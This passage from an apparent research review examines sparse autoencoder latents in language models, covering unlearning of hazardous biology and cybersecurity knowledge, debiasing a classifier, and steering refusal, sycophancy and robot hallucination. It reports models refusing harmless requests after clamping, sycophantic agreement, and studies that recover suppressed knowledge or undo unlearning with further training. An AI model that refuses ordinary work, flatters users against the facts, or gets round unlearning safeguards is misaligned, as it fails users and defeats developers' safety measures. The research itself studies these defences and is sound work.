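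After selection, τb fell to 0.082, not significantly different from zero (p = 0.26). Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability and steering diverge most among the latents that steer best. Their evidence is indirect because they compared the selected latents' steering scores with the whole dictionary's interpretability score, which doesn't show whether the selected latents were themselves less interpretable. The intervals before and after selection also overlap.

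The paper's first version, by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), reports a slightly negative figure of −0.069, but for a different comparison, between interpretability and the percentage gain from selection. A dictionary that steers badly at first needs a smaller absolute improvement to achieve a given percentage gain.

None of these figures measures how often individual latents fail causal tests. A dictionary could have a high average interpretability score even if its least interpretable latents steered best.

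### Choosing layers with latents

In *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection*, Lei, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026) used latents to decide how to edit a model's weights. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on number theory problems, recorded how each weight changed, and then added these changes to the original model in selected layers only.

For each layer, one study found the latent whose average activation on number theory was highest relative to its activation on other subjects. It selected the 14 of 34 layers where this ratio was at least 4. Adding the changes to those layers raised number theory accuracy from 29.6% to 39.4% and significantly improved accuracy in five of seven mathematical subjects. Adding them to every layer did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the seven.

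They also tried to use the latents to filter the edit, keeping only the part of each weight change that lay along the decoder directions of the number theory latents. This produced no significant improvement in any subject. But the filter kept only about 2% to 3.5% of the size of the change, so the failure is weak evidence about whether the model uses those latents. A decoder direction describes part of an activation, and there is no reason to expect a useful change to a weight matrix to lie along a few of them.

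The evidence that latents identified the right layers is also limited. Lei and colleagues did not compare their 14 layers with random sets of the same size. Raising the required ratio from 4 to 4.5 left 11 layers and eliminated all the significant gains, which is surprising if layers with higher ratios are more important. Lei and colleagues attribute this to the loss of three layers that the task needs. They never ablated individual latents, so this study doesn't give a failure rate either.

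### How selection affects the rates

Several common choices in study design make latents seem to pass causal tests more often than they do. Demonstrations such as the clamping experiments in *Scaling Monosemanticity* use examples that the researchers picked. Larger studies often start with latents that are likely to pass. For instance, Cho and colleagues tested only latents whose decoder direction already pointed towards the target word.

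Excluding latents can have the same effect. Hoang and colleagues left nearly half of their factual latents out of the main counts, mostly because ablating them rarely had a measurable effect. A study of whether latents matter at all would miss many likely failures if it excluded this group.

Other choices make failure look more common. Researchers writing about the gap between labels and causes have an incentive to emphasise their most extreme result, as Bal's abstract does with the 77% from the weak dictionary. Tests also miss real effects, especially when they cover only one task or token position. If the neutrino researchers had stopped after the direction head, they would have reported that every validated latent they tested was inert.

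Some results are clearly positive. The groups of latents that Hoang and colleagues ablated always mattered more than matched controls, and in *Null Controls* nearly half of the latents passed a test that almost no control passed. Even in Bal's audit, 20 of the 22 matched latents in the good dictionary fired on their features in both runs.

It is hard to tell which biases are stronger overall. *Null Controls* probably comes closest to measuring how often an accurate label fails to predict a causal effect, and it reports a rate of 30% to 55%, depending on the test. Those figures come from small models and latents with unusually strong associations, so they may not hold for a typical latent in a larger model. A better study would test a random sample of labelled latents on several tasks, set a minimum effect size, and use positive controls to measure how many real effects the test misses. No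 study in the table did all of this.

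## Removing knowledge by clamping latents

Developers may want a model to fail at one body of knowledge, such as hazardous virology, but keep all its other abilities. Researchers call this unlearning. Finding the topic's latents in a dictionary and suppressing them seems like a direct way to do it. This would work only if the model needs those latents for the target knowledge and for nothing else.

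### Measuring what the model has lost

Most studies use WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that stand in for hazardous knowledge. The biology part has 1,273 questions. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. To check what other knowledge the model has kept, researchers use MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. A perfect edit would lower WMDP accuracy to about 25% and leave MMLU accuracy unchanged.

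Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, used the instruction-tuned versions of two small Google models, Gemma-2B and Gemma-2-2B. Gemma-2B answered 44% of the biology questions correctly, but many of those answers could have been guesses, so the researchers kept only the 172 questions that it answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, applied the same filter to Gemma-2-2B and kept 522 questions. The unmodified model scores 100% on a filtered set by construction, so results on it are not comparable with accuracies on the full set.

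The filter doesn't remove every shortcut. The longest option is correct in 42% of the biology questions, and Gemma-2B answered 39 of its 172 questions correctly in every order of the answer options, even without the question in the prompt. For the MMLU check, Farrell and colleagues used questions on history, geography, computer science and human aging, so an edit that ruined the model's knowledge of ordinary biology could still pass.

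Karvonen and colleagues turned this test into a score for whole dictionaries. They try many settings, discard those that lower accuracy on the MMLU questions below 99%, and report the lowest WMDP accuracy among the rest. Choosing the minimum favours settings that did well by luck, so the score is slightly optimistic.

### Choosing and clamping the latents

The basic procedure of Farrell and colleagues has five steps:

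1. Run the model on target text, such as papers on hazardous biology, and on ordinary text from Wikipedia. Record the share of tokens on which each latent is active.
2. Discard latents that are active on more than a small share of the ordinary tokens, such as 1%.
3. Rank the remaining latents by how often they are active on the target text, and keep the top few.
4. While the model answers questions, set each chosen latent to a fixed negative value wherever it is active. Leave it alone wherever it is at zero.
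5. Repeat with different numbers of latents and different negative values, and look for settings that lower WMDP accuracy with little other damage.

For example, a latent that is active on 4% of target tokens and 0.2% of ordinary tokens would pass the second step. A latent that is active on 30% of target tokens and 5% of ordinary tokens would not, although it fires more often on the target text than the first latent does.

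This selection uses only activations, so clamping is the first causal test of the latents. The researchers also tried choosing latents by attribution, which caused slightly fewer side effects in Gemma-2B. Attribution uses the questions themselves to select latents, so it has a greater risk of overfitting to them.

### One latent for evolution

The study's worked example is latent 9163, from the middle of Gemma-2B, which activates on text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. Its activation reached 10.88 on the WMDP text, but only 2.6 on an equally large sample of web text.

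One test question was about why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats that live near people. The latent was active mainly on the words of the correct option, A, which mentions selective pressure.

| Clamped value | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | The probability of A stays above 0.99 |
| −5 | Almost no change |
| −10 to −15 | A loses probability to C |
| −18 to −20 | The probability of C rises above 0.99 |

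Stronger clamps did not change the answer any further. The model's loss on web text began to rise steeply, although it stayed low. Accuracy on the unrelated MMLU questions did not fall for any clamp down to −30.

The clamped model became confident in a wrong answer. If it had only lost the knowledge, it would probably have spread its probability over several options. When the researchers reordered the options, the clamp produced a wrong answer in 19 of the 24 orders. For other latents and questions, the number ranged from 2 to 24.

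They also clamped randomly chosen latents that were active on the same prompt. Some had no effect, and others changed the answer but caused large side effects. Only biology latents changed the answer with few side effects. This control is weaker than it looks, because the clamp acts only where a latent is active, and a biology latent is rarely active on a history question. The encoder alone could therefore explain why there were few side effects.

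### Many latents against fine-tuning

Clamping a single latent affects only some of the questions. On Gemma-2-2B, Farrell and colleagues clamped groups of 10, 20 and 50 latents from an early layer to values from −1 to −100. Clamping 10 latents increased loss on web text less than clamping 20 or 50, but the number of latents made no clear difference to MMLU accuracy.

They compared this with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which trains the model's weights so that activations on target text move towards a random direction while those on other text stay close to their original values. At similar levels of WMDP accuracy, clamping reduced MMLU accuracy more than RMU did, though it increased loss on web text less. They concluded that either the dictionaries or the intervention method would have to improve substantially for clamping to match RMU.

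After RMU, Gemma-2B chose option A on 62% of questions, compared with 25% before. If the correct option is equally likely to be in any position, a model that always answers A scores 25% regardless of what knowledge it retains, so accuracy near chance is weak evidence that the knowledge was removed.

### Why the need for negative values matters

Setting latent 9163 to zero removed everything it contributed, and the model still gave the right answer with a probability above 0.99, so the answer did not depend on that contribution. A negative clamp subtracts more than the latent is adding. If the latent's activation is 2, setting it to zero subtracts 2 times the decoder direction, while clamping it to −20 subtracts 22 times the decoder direction.

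A latent that carries nothing relevant to the answer can produce the same pattern. Suppose the correct option leads its closest rival by a logit margin of

6 + min(0, x₁ + 8)

and only one latent writes to the coordinate x₁. The latent is at 5 on all biology text, so it cannot help the model to tell the right option from the wrong ones. Clamping it to 0 or −5 leaves the margin at 6. At −10 the margin is 4, and below −14 the rival wins. The clamp has pushed x₁ into a range where it interferes with the answer.

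An explanation more favourable to the latent is redundancy. The same information may also be present in other latents or the error term, where the negative value cancels it. The finding that zeroing is ineffective comes from a single latent, so it doesn't rule this out.

Farrell and colleagues tested more directly whether the decoder directions of the biology latents matter. They kept the chosen latents as triggers, but whenever one was active, they clamped a randomly chosen latent instead. If the directions matter, this should be much less effective at removing knowledge. In Gemma-2-2B it was, and it also added more loss. In Gemma-2B, random directions worked just as well. Latent 9163, the study's clearest example, comes from Gemma-2B, where the direction seemed not to matter. The latents in that model may only have detected biology questions, and almost any large edit may have spoiled the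 answers.

### Clamping only when the text is on topic

Later methods have mostly improved how they decide when to intervene. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, clamped a latent only when its activation exceeded a threshold slightly above zero. They did this to avoid clamping on irrelevant text, because they had found that at most 19% of latents were ever exactly zero. This finding is hard to reconcile with a sparse dictionary, so it is unclear how much the higher threshold contributed.

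They also chose latents by comparing hazardous biology with harmless biology instead of with Wikipedia. On the full set of biology questions, clamping five latents to −300 lowered the base Gemma-2-2B model's accuracy from 58.6% to 29.9%. RMU lowered it to 31.5% without reducing MMLU accuracy.

In a variant, the researchers used ten biology latents only as triggers. When any of these exceeded the threshold, the researchers clamped a different latent, automatically labeled as related to refusals, to −500. This lowered biology accuracy to 27.2%, the best result in the study, but MMLU accuracy fell from 57.1% to 53.5%.

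The variant gives little evidence about where the model stores its biology knowledge, because it leaves the biology latents unchanged. It also seems unlikely to work by making the model refuse. A large negative value should suppress refusals if the label is right, and in the one example that the researchers tested adversarially, the clamped model produced gibberish.

Muhamed and colleagues used the whole prompt to decide whether to clamp. Their dynamic guardrails measure the share of tokens on which at least one chosen latent is active. If 40 tokens of a 100-token question activate a chosen latent, the share is 40%. The guardrails intervene when the share exceeds a threshold that only about 5% of ordinary texts exceed. They then clamp every chosen latent at every token, even where it was inactive.

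On the filtered biology questions, the guardrails lowered Gemma-2-2B's accuracy from 100% to 29.6%, compared with 50.0% for RMU and 59.2% for Farrell and colleagues' method. These results are for each method's best setting among those that kept at least 99% of the model's accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions.

Most of the improvement seems to come from deciding when to clamp. Clamping the same latents without the whole-prompt check also removed the target answers at high strengths, but it reduced MMLU accuracy. Once the researchers tuned the threshold, even latents they had chosen only by searching public labels for "Biology" outperformed RMU. This is good evidence that the labels describe when the latents are active, but the edit is far too large to show what the latents do in normal use. In a related experiment, the guardrails clamped 20 latents to −500. If the decoder directions are nearly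 orthogonal, this adds a vector of length about 2,200 at every token.

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, trained a linear classifier on latent activations to recognise target material, and replaced the model's response with "I don't know" whenever the classifier detected it. They did not edit any latents. Accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions fell to 0% in both models they tested. A model that lacked the knowledge and guessed would have scored about 25%, so the 0% reflects blocked answers.

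The classifier's mistakes show that its latents can have little to do with cybersecurity knowledge. Several false alarms came from latents for a style of answering, including one active on phrases such as "The correct answer is". These phrases were common in the target examples, so the classifier had learned to treat them as evidence of cybersecurity.

### Training the model to suppress latents

A clamp needs extra code that runs alongside the model, and anyone with the weights can remove it. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) used latents to change the weights instead. It selected latents that were more active on hazardous text than on harmless text from the same field. It then fine-tuned the model to lower those latents' activations on the hazardous text while keeping the model's activations on the harmless text close to their original values.

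Their evaluation included school and college biology, which makes it stricter than the earlier ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 68.3% to 30.9% on hazardous biology and from 76.8% to 74.1% on ordinary biology. With RMU, the two accuracies were 34.5% and 67.8%. The edited model also wrote less fluently about biology. Its fluency score fell from 1.24 to 0.77 out of 2, compared with 0.56 for RMU.

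Two of the latents suppressed in Gemma-2-2B had labels about flowers and financial crises, but they were also active on text about viral replication and about poisoning and terrorism. Selecting latents only by their labels would have missed them.

Broad topics may be the easiest case for these methods. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji, 2026) argues that ordinary dictionaries are poorly suited to narrower targets, such as the facts about one person, because training mainly rewards reconstructing the largest parts of the activations. In a Qwen model trained on facts about fictional authors, they found that the main directions of variation in the background text had about 329 times the energy (squared length) of the main directions left in the target text after removing the background. Explaining another 0.3% of the background would therefore reduce the error as much as capturing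 all of that target-specific part.

To solve this, they train the autoencoder so that different phrasings of facts about the same author activate similar latents, and unrelated text activates different ones. They report that removing these latents works substantially better than removing ordinary ones and about as well as RMU.

### Where the results stand

The table gives accuracies in percent for the methods tested on WMDP. The RMU columns show RMU's results from the same study. The first two rows use only questions that the model had answered correctly in every order of the answer choices.

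| Method | Model and topic | Target, before → after | Target, RMU | MMLU, before → after | MMLU, RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed clamping | Gemma-2-2B, biology | 100 → 59.2 | 50.0 | 100 → 99.0 | 99.5 |
| Dynamic guardrails | Gemma-2-2B, biology | 100 → 29.6 | 50.0 | 100 → 99.3 | 99.5 |
| Clamping above a threshold | Gemma-2-2B, biology | 58.6 → 29.9 | 31.5 | 57.1 → 55.2 | 58.3 |
| Clamping a refusal latent | Gemma-2-2B, biology | 58.6 → 27.2 | 31.5 | 57.1 → 53.5 | 58.3 |
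| Training latents down | Llama-3.1-8B, biology | 68.3 → 30.9 | 34.5 | 61.2 → 60.3 | 59.5 |
| Training latents down | Gemma-2-2B, biology | 55.3 → 29.7 | 27.8 | 46.3 → 46.3 | 42.8 |
| Training latents down | Llama-3.1-8B, cybersecurity | 41.0 → 29.4 | 33.7 | 61.2 → 58.9 | 61.2 |
| Training latents down | Gemma-2-2B, cybersecurity | 33.9 → 27.3 | 28.7 | 46.3 → 46.3 | 44.8 |
| "I don't know" gate | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, cybersecurity | 32.8 → 0.0 | 28.2 | 36.0 → 35.5 | 32.2 |
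| "I don't know" gate | Gemma-3-1B, cybersecurity | 32.2 → 0.0 | 25.7 | 35.9 → 34.5 | 33.4 |

On these measures, latent-based methods lost to RMU in 2024 but have since matched or beaten it in most comparisons. The evidence is still fairly thin, because the models are small and the developers of each new method also ran the RMU baseline themselves. Some models tested on cybersecurity also scored less than 10 points above chance before unlearning, so they had little knowledge to remove.

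The table also cannot show whether suppressing other latents would have worked as well. Seo and Kim tested this in *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), using LLaDA-8B, a model that writes by gradually filling in masked tokens. They trained the model to shrink its activations along the decoder directions of 64 latents in each of three layers. For comparison, they did the same with random latents from the same dictionaries and with random directions.

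| Directions suppressed | Cybersecurity accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 64.6% |
| Latents selected for cybersecurity | 26.8% | 60.3% |
| Random latents | 30.2% | 61.7% |
| Random directions | 32.4% | 62.2% |

Clamping random latents reduced cybersecurity accuracy about four fifths as much as clamping the selected latents did, and it reduced MMLU accuracy less. Suppressing either selected latents or random directions at this strength also made the model give empty responses to about 90% of cybersecurity prompts. Much of the apparent forgetting was therefore general damage to the model.

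At a weaker setting, the selected latents lowered cybersecurity accuracy by an average of 1.9 points across three training runs, compared with 0.5 points for random latents at the same MMLU accuracy. But random directions matched the selected latents. A follow-up with a new dictionary was more favourable to the selected latents, though it used a single run and the researchers designed it after seeing the earlier results.

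This model generates text differently from the others, and the researchers changed its weights instead of clamping latents. The percentages may therefore not apply to the other studies, but the control would be just as useful in them.

### Is the knowledge gone or only suppressed?

Clamping latents while the model runs doesn't change its weights, so the knowledge returns as soon as someone removes the clamp. Farrell and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that clamping could still help when users can access a model only through a company's servers. It is harder to determine whether the model can still use the knowledge while the clamp is in place.

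The format of the questions affects the measured result. A model can score low on multiple-choice questions because it prefers one letter or has stopped producing usable text. Different tests can also give different results for the same edit. When Muhamed and colleagues applied their guardrails to a model trained on the Harry Potter books, its score on questions about the books fell by 95%, but its ability to reproduce passages from them fell by only 45%.

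Knowledge can also survive outside the clamped latents. In *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) recovered 90 of 91 answers that a clamp on biology latents had suppressed. The latents kept their clamped values throughout, so they were not the only route to the answers. In a separate test on refusals, the researchers traced most of the recovery to the error term. The biology result is weaker evidence that the knowledge itself survived, because the researchers aimed for answers they already knew, and the experiment may have supplied some of the information.

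Further training can undo unlearning too. Muhamed and colleagues found that it restored accuracy gradually in a model with guardrails and faster in an RMU model. They trained the models on the WMDP questions themselves, so the models may have learned the answers from scratch.

Changing the weights does not guarantee deletion either. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) reports that most approximate unlearning methods leave the information recoverable from intermediate layers, even when tests of the model's output indicate success. Ashuach and colleagues also warn that some information may persist after their fine-tuning.

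The most direct test of deletion is to compare the model with one that never learned the material. This is impractical for hazardous biology but possible with invented facts. Li and colleagues used a benchmark of questions about fictional authors and trained a comparison model without the target authors. That model still reproduced 34.4% of the wording of the correct answers, because some of it is easy to guess. The model with the "I don't know" gate reproduced only 28.6%. The two models also differed clearly in how strongly they favoured true answers over false ones (p = 0.0001). The gate suppressed more of the correct wording than removing the knowledge would have, so the low score is not evidence that any knowledge was removed.

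## Removing unwanted behaviours through latents

Unlearning aims to stop a model from answering certain questions, whereas removing a behaviour aims to change how the model uses abilities it keeps. The target is a disposition, such as complying with harmful requests, or a shortcut, such as guessing people's professions from their gender. The model should generalise differently afterwards, so the test must include inputs on which the unwanted rule and the intended rule give different answers. For example, if every nurse in the test data is a woman, accuracy cannot show which rule a classifier follows.

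General damage to the model is also less likely to look like success when the goal is to remove a classifier's shortcut. A damaged model can score as if it had forgotten virology, but damage rarely makes a classifier more accurate on the cases its shortcut gets wrong. High refusal scores are easier to get, since a model that refuses everything also refuses every harmful request, so tests of refusal need to include harmless requests too.

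### A classifier that learned gender instead of profession

Marks and colleagues developed a method called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming) and tested it on a dataset of short professional biographies. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. They trained one linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M and another on those of Gemma-2-2B, then applied four steps:

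1. Rank latents by attribution, using the estimated effect of zero ablation on the classifier's log-probability for the correct training label. This left 67 latents for Pythia and 46 for Gemma.
2. Have a person inspect the text that activates each latent and the tokens it promotes, and judge whether it is relevant to the profession. The judge rejected 55 of the Pythia latents and 43 of the Gemma latents, including some that promote female-associated language in biographies of women.
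3. Set the rejected latents to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the linear classifier on the same biased training set, using activations from the ablated model.

None of these steps uses a labelled biography of a male nurse or a female professor. The table gives three percentages for the test set: how often the prediction matched the person's profession, how often it matched the profession that gender alone would suggest, and the accuracy on profession in whichever of the four groups had the lowest. A classifier that ignores gender would score about 50% on the second measure.

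| Classifier | Profession (Pythia / Gemma) | Gender (Pythia / Gemma) | Worst group (Pythia / Gemma) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 / 67.7 | 87.4 / 81.9 | 24.4 / 18.2 |
| Random latents ablated | 61.8 / 67.3 | 87.5 / 82.3 | 24.4 / 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 / 76.0 | 54.0 / 51.5 | 76.0 / 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 / 95.0 | 52.0 / 52.4 | 89.0 / 92.9 |
| Latents chosen using test labels | 88.5 / 80.8 | 54.3 / 53.7 | 62.9 / 56.7 |
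| Neurons chosen using test labels | 75.5 / 65.1 | 73.2 / 84.3 | 41.5 / 5.6 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 / 90.2 | 60.1 / 50.1 | 67.7 / 86.7 |
| Oracle, trained on balanced data | 93.0 / 95.0 | 49.4 / 50.6 | 91.9 / 93.1 |

The first two percentages also give the classifier's profession accuracy separately for people who fit the training pattern and people who don't. Suppose P is the overall profession accuracy and G is the gender accuracy, both as fractions. A correct profession prediction also matches gender for male professors and female nurses, but not for female professors and male nurses. If the four groups are the same size, profession accuracy is therefore P + G − 0.5 for people who fit the pattern and P − G + 0.5 for those who don't.

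The original Pythia classifier scores 99.3% on the first group and 24.5% on the second, so it follows gender about three quarters of the time when gender and profession conflict. After SHIFT, it scores 92.5% and 84.5%. In Gemma, the ablation raises accuracy on the second group from 35.8% to 74.5%, but lowers it on the first from 99.6% to 77.5%. The rejected latents in Gemma must also have carried useful information about profession.

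Retraining the classifier fixes this, giving 97.4% and 92.6%. The training data are as biased as before, but the ablation has removed much of the gender information from the activations, so the new classifier has to rely on something else. It performs almost as well as the oracle, which was trained on balanced data that SHIFT never used.

The comparison with neurons is more informative than the one with randomly chosen latents, which are a weak control. Almost no neurons were interpretable enough for a person to choose among them, so Marks and colleagues used the labelled test data to find the neurons with the largest estimated effect on gender accuracy, and replaced each one's activation with its average. Even with the help of those labels, the neuron edit did much worse than SHIFT, and in Gemma it made the classifier follow gender slightly more often.

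Choosing latents with the same labels worked about as well as choosing them by the person's judgement, though it gave a lower worst-group accuracy in Pythia. The concept bottleneck, which classifies each biography only by how closely its activations match a list of concept vectors, beat SHIFT in Gemma until the researchers retrained the classifier. So latents have a less clear advantage over other interpretable methods than over neurons.

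The SHIFT result is good evidence that the classifiers depended on the rejected latents as a group, and that the person's labels were accurate enough to act on. But it comes from a single task with an obvious shortcut. A person who did not recognise the shortcut, or who faced thousands of candidate latents instead of 67, might do much worse.

### The automated version: spurious correlation removal

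Karvonen and colleagues adapted SHIFT into a score for comparing dictionaries, called spurious correlation removal. They train a probe on data in which two labels coincide, such as profession and gender, then ablate the k latents most associated with the unwanted label. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), which uses the same score, describes it as the share of the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation that the ablation recovers. As a formula, this is

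S = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_clean − A_biased)

where each A is accuracy for the intended label on balanced data, and A_clean comes from a probe trained without the correlation. If the biased probe scores 65%, the clean one 95% and the biased one after ablation 80%, then S is 15/30, or 0.5.

The automated test differs from SHIFT in three ways. A second probe, trained on the unwanted label, chooses the latents instead of a person, so the method needs gender labels, which SHIFT did not. The automated test also does not retrain the biased probe after the ablation, although retraining accounted for half or more of the improvement in Gemma's accuracy. Finally, the score relies on stored activations, as in targeted probe perturbation, so it cannot show whether the model uses the latents.

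Karvonen and colleagues chose zero ablation because it is a demanding test. Zeroing latents removes a concept only if the ablated set includes all the latents that represent it, whereas clamping a few latents to extreme values can change a behaviour even if many others also represent the concept.

Chanin's audit, discussed earlier, recommended against using the score for reasons beyond noise. On artificial activations with known features, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones when ten latents were ablated. The score still correlated at 0.65 with how closely the trained dictionaries matched the true features. That correlation fell to −0.15 with 100 latents ablated and −0.64 with 500, so better dictionaries tended to score worse. On Gemma-2-2B, the score also fell during training for two of four dictionaries, even with ten latents ablated.

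One possible explanation is that the test ablates a fixed number of latents. A perfect dictionary represents gender with one latent, so ablating ten also removes nine others, some of which the probe may need. A dictionary that splits gender into ten latents would lose only gender.

The formula also makes the score very sensitive to small changes in accuracy when the biased and clean probes perform similarly. If the biased probe is 90% accurate and the clean one is 92% accurate, a one-point change in accuracy moves the score by 0.5. Reporting the three accuracies separately would make such cases easy to spot.

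### Strengthening refusal

Developers of chat models may want to change a disposition that has no single correct label. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse more harmful requests by clamping one latent to a high value. They trained a TopK sparse autoencoder with 24,576 latents on the residual stream after the sixth layer.

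They found fewer than 100 candidates by recording which latents were active on at least two tokens while the model refused a single harmful request. They clamped candidates' activations to 12 on a sample of 250 prompts from Wild Guard, a benchmark of harmful and harmless requests, and chose latent 22373 because it increased refusals most consistently. The table compares two strengths of this clamp with a system prompt that tells the model to consider safety, and with a method that makes attention heads focus more on that prompt. The multi-turn attacks are conversations designed to lead the model into harmful answers.

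| Intervention | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | MMLU | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 55.9% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 29.4% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Attention steering | 91.6% | 56.4% | 67.7% | 56.3% | 69.1% |
| Latent clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 42.7% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
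| Latent clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 32.6% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

The clamp clearly increased refusals, and the multi-turn result suggests that the effect extends beyond the benchmark used to choose the latent. But the model also refused more harmless requests. At a strength of 10, refusals rose by 32 percentage points for harmful requests and by 35 for harmless ones. At 12, they rose by 38 and 62. The latent therefore seems to control refusal without improving the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The system prompt did not improve that ability on this benchmark either, but it reduced successful multi-turn attacks at least as much as the clamp did, with almost no loss of general ability.

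The loss of general ability is harder to explain, because O'Brien and colleagues found no case in which the model refused a benchmark question. Instead, it gave wrong answers. Accuracy fell in every MMLU category, including mathematics, and the clamped model chose option C far more often than any other.

To test whether refusal itself caused the damage, they clamped a latent related to Western philosophy. This could reduce benchmark accuracy even more than clamping the refusal latent did. The model also began making things up, in one case claiming that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. This is good evidence that much of the damage comes from clamping a latent this strongly rather than from a special conflict between safety and ability. It fits Anthropic's finding that accuracy fell sharply beyond a certain steering strength for all 29 of its social-bias latents.

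The researchers then clamped a refusal latent to 2.5 in Llama-3.1-8B. On Wild Guard, refusals rose from 59.8% to 80.0% for harmful requests and from 3.1% to 11.9% for harmless ones, a better trade-off than in Phi-3 Mini. But accuracy on MMLU, a test of general ability, fell from 68.0% to 59.1%. On XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, refusals of harmless requests reportedly rose from 8.0% to 60.65%. That figure is identical to the model's GSM8K accuracy in the same table, so one of the two may be a copying error.

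### Refusal and sycophancy as combinations of latents

An informal study on an online forum gives some idea of how many latents such behaviours involve. The researchers started with vectors that already changed the behaviour of Phi-3 Mini, then searched for a few latents whose decoder directions added up to roughly each vector.

For refusal, two latents were enough to match or exceed the original vector's effect without lowering MMLU accuracy. The text that activated them suggested that both were related to refusal, one of them more to apologies. Other ways of decomposing the vector gave the same two latents. Using more or fewer latents gave worse results. The evaluation used only 100 samples and one automated judge.

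Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user whatever the facts, was much harder to reduce to a few latents. The researchers built a vector from the difference between sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers to multiple-choice questions. When they added this vector, the model agreed with a user's claim that everyone should eat candy for every meal. A combination of three latents had a weaker effect. The model replied "Yes, I agree", but then explained why this was a bad idea. In two Gemma models, no small combination of latents reproduced the vector's effect at all.

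The text that activates the latents may explain why. One latent was active on answers that were sometimes wrong, another on repeated phrases, and a third on multiple-choice text after the answer had appeared. Single latents from the decomposition were also most active on the correct option in 56.1% of MMLU questions, although they did much worse on a second benchmark. The original vector may therefore have mixed sycophancy with correctness and question format. These experiments added sycophancy instead of removing it, so they do not show whether ablating the same latents would make a sycophantic model more honest.

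### A robot that acts as if it had grasped the object

*Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) applies latents to models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. These models sometimes close the gripper on empty air, then move as if carrying and setting down an object they never picked up. The researchers call this state hallucination.

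They trained dictionaries on the activations for image patches and sorted the robot's attempts into three groups: successes without hallucination, failures with it, and failures without it. For each latent, they averaged its activation over one region of the image, such as the gripper, took the highest value during each attempt, and averaged within each group. Writing these averages as m_S, m_H and m_F, their score for choosing latents to suppress simplifies to

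2.5 m_H − 1.5 m_S − m_F

A high score means the latent is more active in failures with hallucination than in either of the other groups. Including ordinary failures helps exclude latents that only detect that something has gone wrong.

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned each model instead of clamping latents while the robot acts. On failed attempts, training lowered the activations of the five highest-scoring combinations of latent and image region, and on successful attempts, it raised the activations of five combinations associated with success. For comparison, they trained another copy of each model to make the actions from the hallucinated failures less likely.

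| Model and simulator | Training | Attempts with hallucination | Tasks completed | Completed without hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Plus | None | 70.0% | 26.0% | 16.0% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Plus | Against failed actions | 84.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Plus | Latents | 44.0% | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | None | 40.0% | 41.9% | 39.0% |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | Against failed actions | 60.0% | 4.8% | 3.8% |
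| π0.5, RoboCasa | Latents | 22.9% | 54.3% | 52.4% |

In 50 attempts with a real robot arm, the rate of completion without hallucination rose by an average of 20 percentage points. The side effects seem moderate, since 89% of the tasks and individual movements that had gone well before training still went well afterwards.

General damage cannot easily explain these results, because the robots completed more tasks. But the researchers did not report training on random latents, or on similarly active latents with no link to hallucination, so it is unclear how much the choice of latents mattered. Choosing latents without regard to image region reduced hallucination less, to an average of 45.8% instead of 33.5%, which is some evidence that the choice mattered.

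The fall in the latents' activations after training is weak evidence about their causal role. They may have been active because a hallucination was under way, in which case they would be less active whenever the robot made fewer mistakes. Training also penalises what the encoder detects, and the model could reduce the penalty by representing the same information in a direction the encoder doesn't detect.

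### What makes a behaviour easier or harder to remove

A behaviour that depends on many latents may not change until an edit removes enough of them. Suppose that being female adds 4 to a classifier's score for "nurse", spread evenly over 20 latents (0.2 each), while the text about a woman's work as a professor subtracts 3. Removing five latents reduces the 4 to 3, so the two effects cancel, and removing a sixth changes the answer. A researcher who removed the latents one at a time would see no change in the answer and conclude that none of them mattered.

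Larger dictionaries can make this worse by splitting concepts more finely. Karvonen and colleagues found that spurious correlation removal scores fell for most designs as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Ablating more latents did not eliminate the pattern. Matryoshka dictionaries, which keep some broad latents alongside the narrow ones, generally improved with size in Gemma-2-2B but had no such advantage in Pythia-160M. The score's weaknesses make these comparisons tentative.

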